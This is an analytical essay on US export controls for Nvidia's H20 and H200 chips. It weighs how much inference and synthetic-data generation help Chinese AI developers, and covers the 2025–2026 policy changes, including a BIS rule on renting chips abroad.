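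The share of a project's resources used to generate text varies as much as the absolute amount. Creating R1's fine-tuning data took 3.4 per cent of the GPU-hours in DeepSeek's cost table, which leaves out the base model. In the Olmo 3 project, generating text, including the rollouts for reinforcement learning, took about a quarter of all the energy. If a Chinese developer with proportions similar to Olmo 3's moved all of its generation onto H20s, it could do about a third more of everything else on its other chips. That gain would be useful, but much smaller than the gain from a new supply of training chips.

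H20s can also speed up training without generating any training data. A company that serves its users with H20s can use its better chips for training instead. For ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, which have a great many users, this may speed up training more than generating data on H20s does. The case for a ban therefore depends less on how well synthetic data works.

### Better problems and better teachers

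More generated text improves models, but more chips don't automatically produce the most useful text. In *X-Coder*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on reasoning traces for invented programming problems. Increasing the number of problems from 32,000 to 200,000, with one solution each, raised its LiveCodeBench score from 43.7 to 62.7 per cent, or about 7 points per doubling. When the total was fixed at 64,000 solutions, 64,000 problems with one solution each worked better than 16,000 with four, and 8,000 with eight did worst. A developer with spare H20s can easily sample more solutions to old problems, but gains more from new problems, which are harder to produce.

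The teacher's quality also mattered. In a smaller test with 32,000 problems, a pipeline built on one open 35-billion-parameter Qwen model raised the student's score by 10.2 points, while one that used stronger models, including some from OpenAI, raised it by 18.4. Chips can't replace a good teacher, but a developer with access to a competitor's model can buy answers from it.

### What could replace the H20

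IFP and Somala both want a ban, but they describe China's alternatives very differently. IFP estimates that the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip at the time, had about 60 per cent of an H100's inference performance, and that Huawei had stockpiled enough parts to make around one million 910Cs. Those chips would provide as much inference as 600,000 H100s. If an H20 provides 20 per cent more inference than an H100, the Chinese order would be equivalent to 1.56 million H100s, so Huawei's whole stockpile would have replaced less than half of it.

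Somala emphasises how much inference China could already do. Chinese companies had stockpiled A100s, A800s and H800s, and Somala estimates that a chip one generation old gives 60 to 70 per cent of a current chip's inference performance. Many of China's supposed clusters of 10,000 GPUs were separate groups of chips in different places. This separation makes them poor for training but matters little for generating traces, as Prime Intellect showed with volunteers' machines. This weakens Somala's case for banning the H20, because the more inference China can do on older chips, the less a ban achieves. Somala replies that controls take one to two years to have their full effect, so waiting would make a ban weaker still.

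Somala also claims that Chinese developers' more efficient models could outweigh a shortage of chips. With one-fifteenth of the hardware but 30 times the efficiency, China could run twice as much inference as the United States. The efficiency figure comes from comparing DeepSeek's R1 with OpenAI's o1, which Somala estimates costs about 27 times as much. But DeepSeek published its methods, so American developers could adopt them, and one model's advantage over another in early 2025 doesn't establish a lasting difference between the countries.

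Smuggling is another source of chips. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips, less than a fifth of the value of the H20 order.

Chinese chips have since improved. DIGITIMES's *Iluvatar CoreX Tiangai 300 tops Nvidia H200 in select AI inference tests* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Iluvatar CoreX published results in which its next chip beat the H200, a newer Nvidia chip than the H100, in some inference work. The company chose and ran the tests itself. The tests also don't measure how many chips it can make, and supply was the main obstacle to replacing the H20 in 2025.

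### Fine-tuning on the H20, rollouts on the H200

The *X-Coder* experiments also show how poorly the labels "inference chip" and "training chip" describe what developers do. For the 7-billion-parameter model, Wu and colleagues used the two kinds of chip as follows:

| | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 128 H20s | 32 H200s |
| Time | 220 hours | 7 days |
| GPU-hours | 28,160 | 5,376 |
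| LiveCodeBench, before and after | 17.5% → 60.3% | 60.3% → 62.9% |

The H20, supposedly an inference chip, did pure gradient training, while reinforcement learning, which consists largely of generation, ran on the H200. One would expect the reverse. But the H200 has H100-level arithmetic, and it has more memory than the H20 and reads it faster. It is better at both jobs, so its use for reinforcement learning doesn't suggest that the H20 is bad at rollouts.

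Training on the H20s produced 43 of the 45 points gained. H20s are slow at arithmetic, so at full speed their 28,160 hours equal about 4,200 H200-hours. The run was probably inefficient too. If the 200,000 traces averaged 15,000 tokens, eight epochs would take about 10²¹ operations, or 7 per cent of what the H20s could have performed in that time.

The model learned from traces by DeepSeek-R1 and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model, which together produced 1.6 million candidate solutions. If each was 10,000 tokens long, generating them at the speed of DeepSeek's live service would take about 2,400 GPU-hours. Fine-tuning could therefore have used more GPU-hours than generation even though the student model was small, partly because fine-tuning ran on slow chips.

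Tencent may also have used H20s for much heavier training. IFP cites the company's own reports as evidence that it may have trained its Hunyuan-Large model on them. If training time scales with arithmetic speed, pre-training DeepSeek-V3 on H20s instead of H800s would take about 18 million GPU-hours, or 75 days on 10,000 chips. That would be expensive, but 10,000 chips are less than 1 per cent of the order that IFP wanted to stop.

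### The case for exporting

The policy writer Anton Leicht made the best argument for exports in *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports*, after the Trump administration had cleared the chip for sale. He accepts that the H20 helps to improve existing models, but argues that a country with only H20s couldn't build a competitive frontier model. This is a claim about cost rather than technical impossibility, and the calculation for DeepSeek-V3 suggests that whether it holds depends on how many chips the country has and how far the frontier has moved.

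Leicht's main argument is that banning the export of inference chips could provoke China. American controls had targeted frontier development and left China free to use AI throughout its economy. A ban would suggest that the United States now wanted to hold back the whole Chinese economy. China might respond with sabotage, a state-run AI programme, tighter limits on rare materials or faster plans to take Taiwan. If the United States is already winning, Leicht reasons, it has little to gain from risking this. The argument's weakness is that nobody knows how China would react, and Leicht doesn't claim to.

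Exports could also slow the development of a Chinese alternative, because Chinese companies have less reason to adapt their software to Huawei's chips while Nvidia's are better and available. Leicht expects Chinese production to meet domestic demand eventually whatever the United States does, so exports would give China a few years of extra inference but delay a closely integrated Chinese system. IFP counters that Nvidia could sell every chip it made, so each H20 took up manufacturing capacity that could have produced better chips for American and allied buyers.

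Leicht also sees a serious objection to the exports on the administration's own terms, because every H20 used in China frees a Huawei chip to be sold abroad, where it would compete with the American technology that the administration wants other countries to adopt. Leicht considers a compromise in which the United States bans exports but lets Chinese companies rent H20s in data centres abroad. Nvidia would still earn money and China would keep access to inference, but Leicht thinks China would not want to depend on foreign computing that others could switch off at any moment.

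### From the H20 to the H200

In April 2025, shortly after IFP published its argument, the US government told Nvidia that H20 exports violated a rule on chips for Chinese supercomputers, as IFP had recommended. IFP calculated that the buyers could comply with the rule only by splitting their 1.3 million chips among some 500 data centres with fewer than about 2,700 H20s each. Such a limit hinders training more than generation. Generating as much text as the Olmo 3 project did would take 2 to 6 million H20-hours, or one to three months at a single site of that size.

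The halt lasted about three months. The administration then assured Nvidia that it could resume sales, as *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) describes. Three months was too short to test whether losing the H20 would slow Chinese developers, especially if controls take a year or more to have an effect. China's government meanwhile warned its companies against using the H20, according to Leicht, and banned another Nvidia chip.

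In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. The chips had to pass through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 per cent tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The decision largely removed the distinction between training chips and inference chips on which Leicht's argument depends.

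In July 2026 a US commerce official, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that only a very small quantity of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, as Quaggin reported in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026). Deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent began in August, after China began approving imports case by case. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, each company had US permission for up to about 100,000 chips, but most of these had to stay outside the mainland.

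Together, 200,000 H200s can do about as much arithmetic as the 1.3 million H20s in the disputed order, but they have only as much memory bandwidth as about 240,000 H20s. China's own import policy also limited supply for part of this period by delaying chips, so its government seems to have been willing to give up some computing to protect its own chipmakers.

On 17 November 2026, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping US-approved AI chips to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the halt cast doubt on the future of the licensing agreement between the two governments.

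### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could still use American chips remotely in other countries' data centres. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers US export controls, issued a rule to restrict this. According to BIS (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions.

The rule took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence for advanced chips that will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing to companies whose headquarters or parent company is in China. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it works with. An H100 performs about 990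 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or about 15,800 units, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s.

This number of chips could generate R1's fine-tuning data in under seven hours, or do all the work listed in DeepSeek's cost table for R1 in about eight days. Generating data on Olmo 3's scale would take between seven weeks and four and a half months, and pre-training DeepSeek-V3 would take nearly five months. The rule therefore barely restricts trace distillation, but makes it difficult to pre-train a large model or run reinforcement learning at Beam's scale.

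The limit applies to a single data centre or to a group of data centres that share work over a network. Training needs closely connected chips, whereas a company can generate traces at several unconnected sites and collect the text, so the rule again restricts generation less than training. The rule also covers only certain export categories, and IFP put the H20 in different ones in 2025. If that classification still applies, the rule would not cover a foreign data centre that used only H20s.

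Data centres that already provide this much computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. The main evidence of the rule's effect so far is therefore Moonshot's forecast that the time between its major releases could double if it lost all access to overseas computing. If the pace of releases is proportional to computing, chips rented abroad provide about half of Moonshot's computing. The forecast assumes a complete loss, which may not happen. Because it covers training as well as generation, it is evidence that chip supply limits Chinese developers, but not that a shortage of serving hardware alone would have the same effect.

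The rental market may already be reacting. The Business Times reported that Asian data centres were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. The price of renting an Nvidia B300 chip had fallen 7 per cent since the end of October, to $7.19 an hour, though such a small change could have other causes.

### Inference capacity grows faster than arithmetic

Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, which implies that each unit of computing capacity supported nearly 1.8 times as much inference as a year earlier. The 4.6-fold estimate, from Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, uses an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic speed. Li (2026) introduced the index in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*.

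This counts against Somala's claim that older chips stay useful for inference much longer than for training. Somala based it on a long-term trend in which arithmetic speed tripled every two years while memory bandwidth grew only 1.6-fold, so new chips improved less at inference than at arithmetic. But the latest chips have improved more at inference for AI agents than at arithmetic. If world capacity keeps growing 4.6-fold a year, a fixed stock of H20s loses nearly four-fifths of its share in a year, which makes access to new chips more important relative to past exports.

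It also supports one of IFP's recommendations, to add memory bandwidth to the measures in export rules. A limit based only on arithmetic performance, such as the one in the November rule, allows more and more token generation as chips improve in other ways.

Faster growth in capacity hasn't made chips for serving models plentiful. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for generated tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. China is in a weaker position than the United States. It has received about 10 per cent of the world's AI computing since 2022, compared with 72 per cent for the United States, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. A developer short of chips has to choose between generating training data and serving paying customers, so even data that needs relatively few GPU-hours can be expensive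 in lost revenue.
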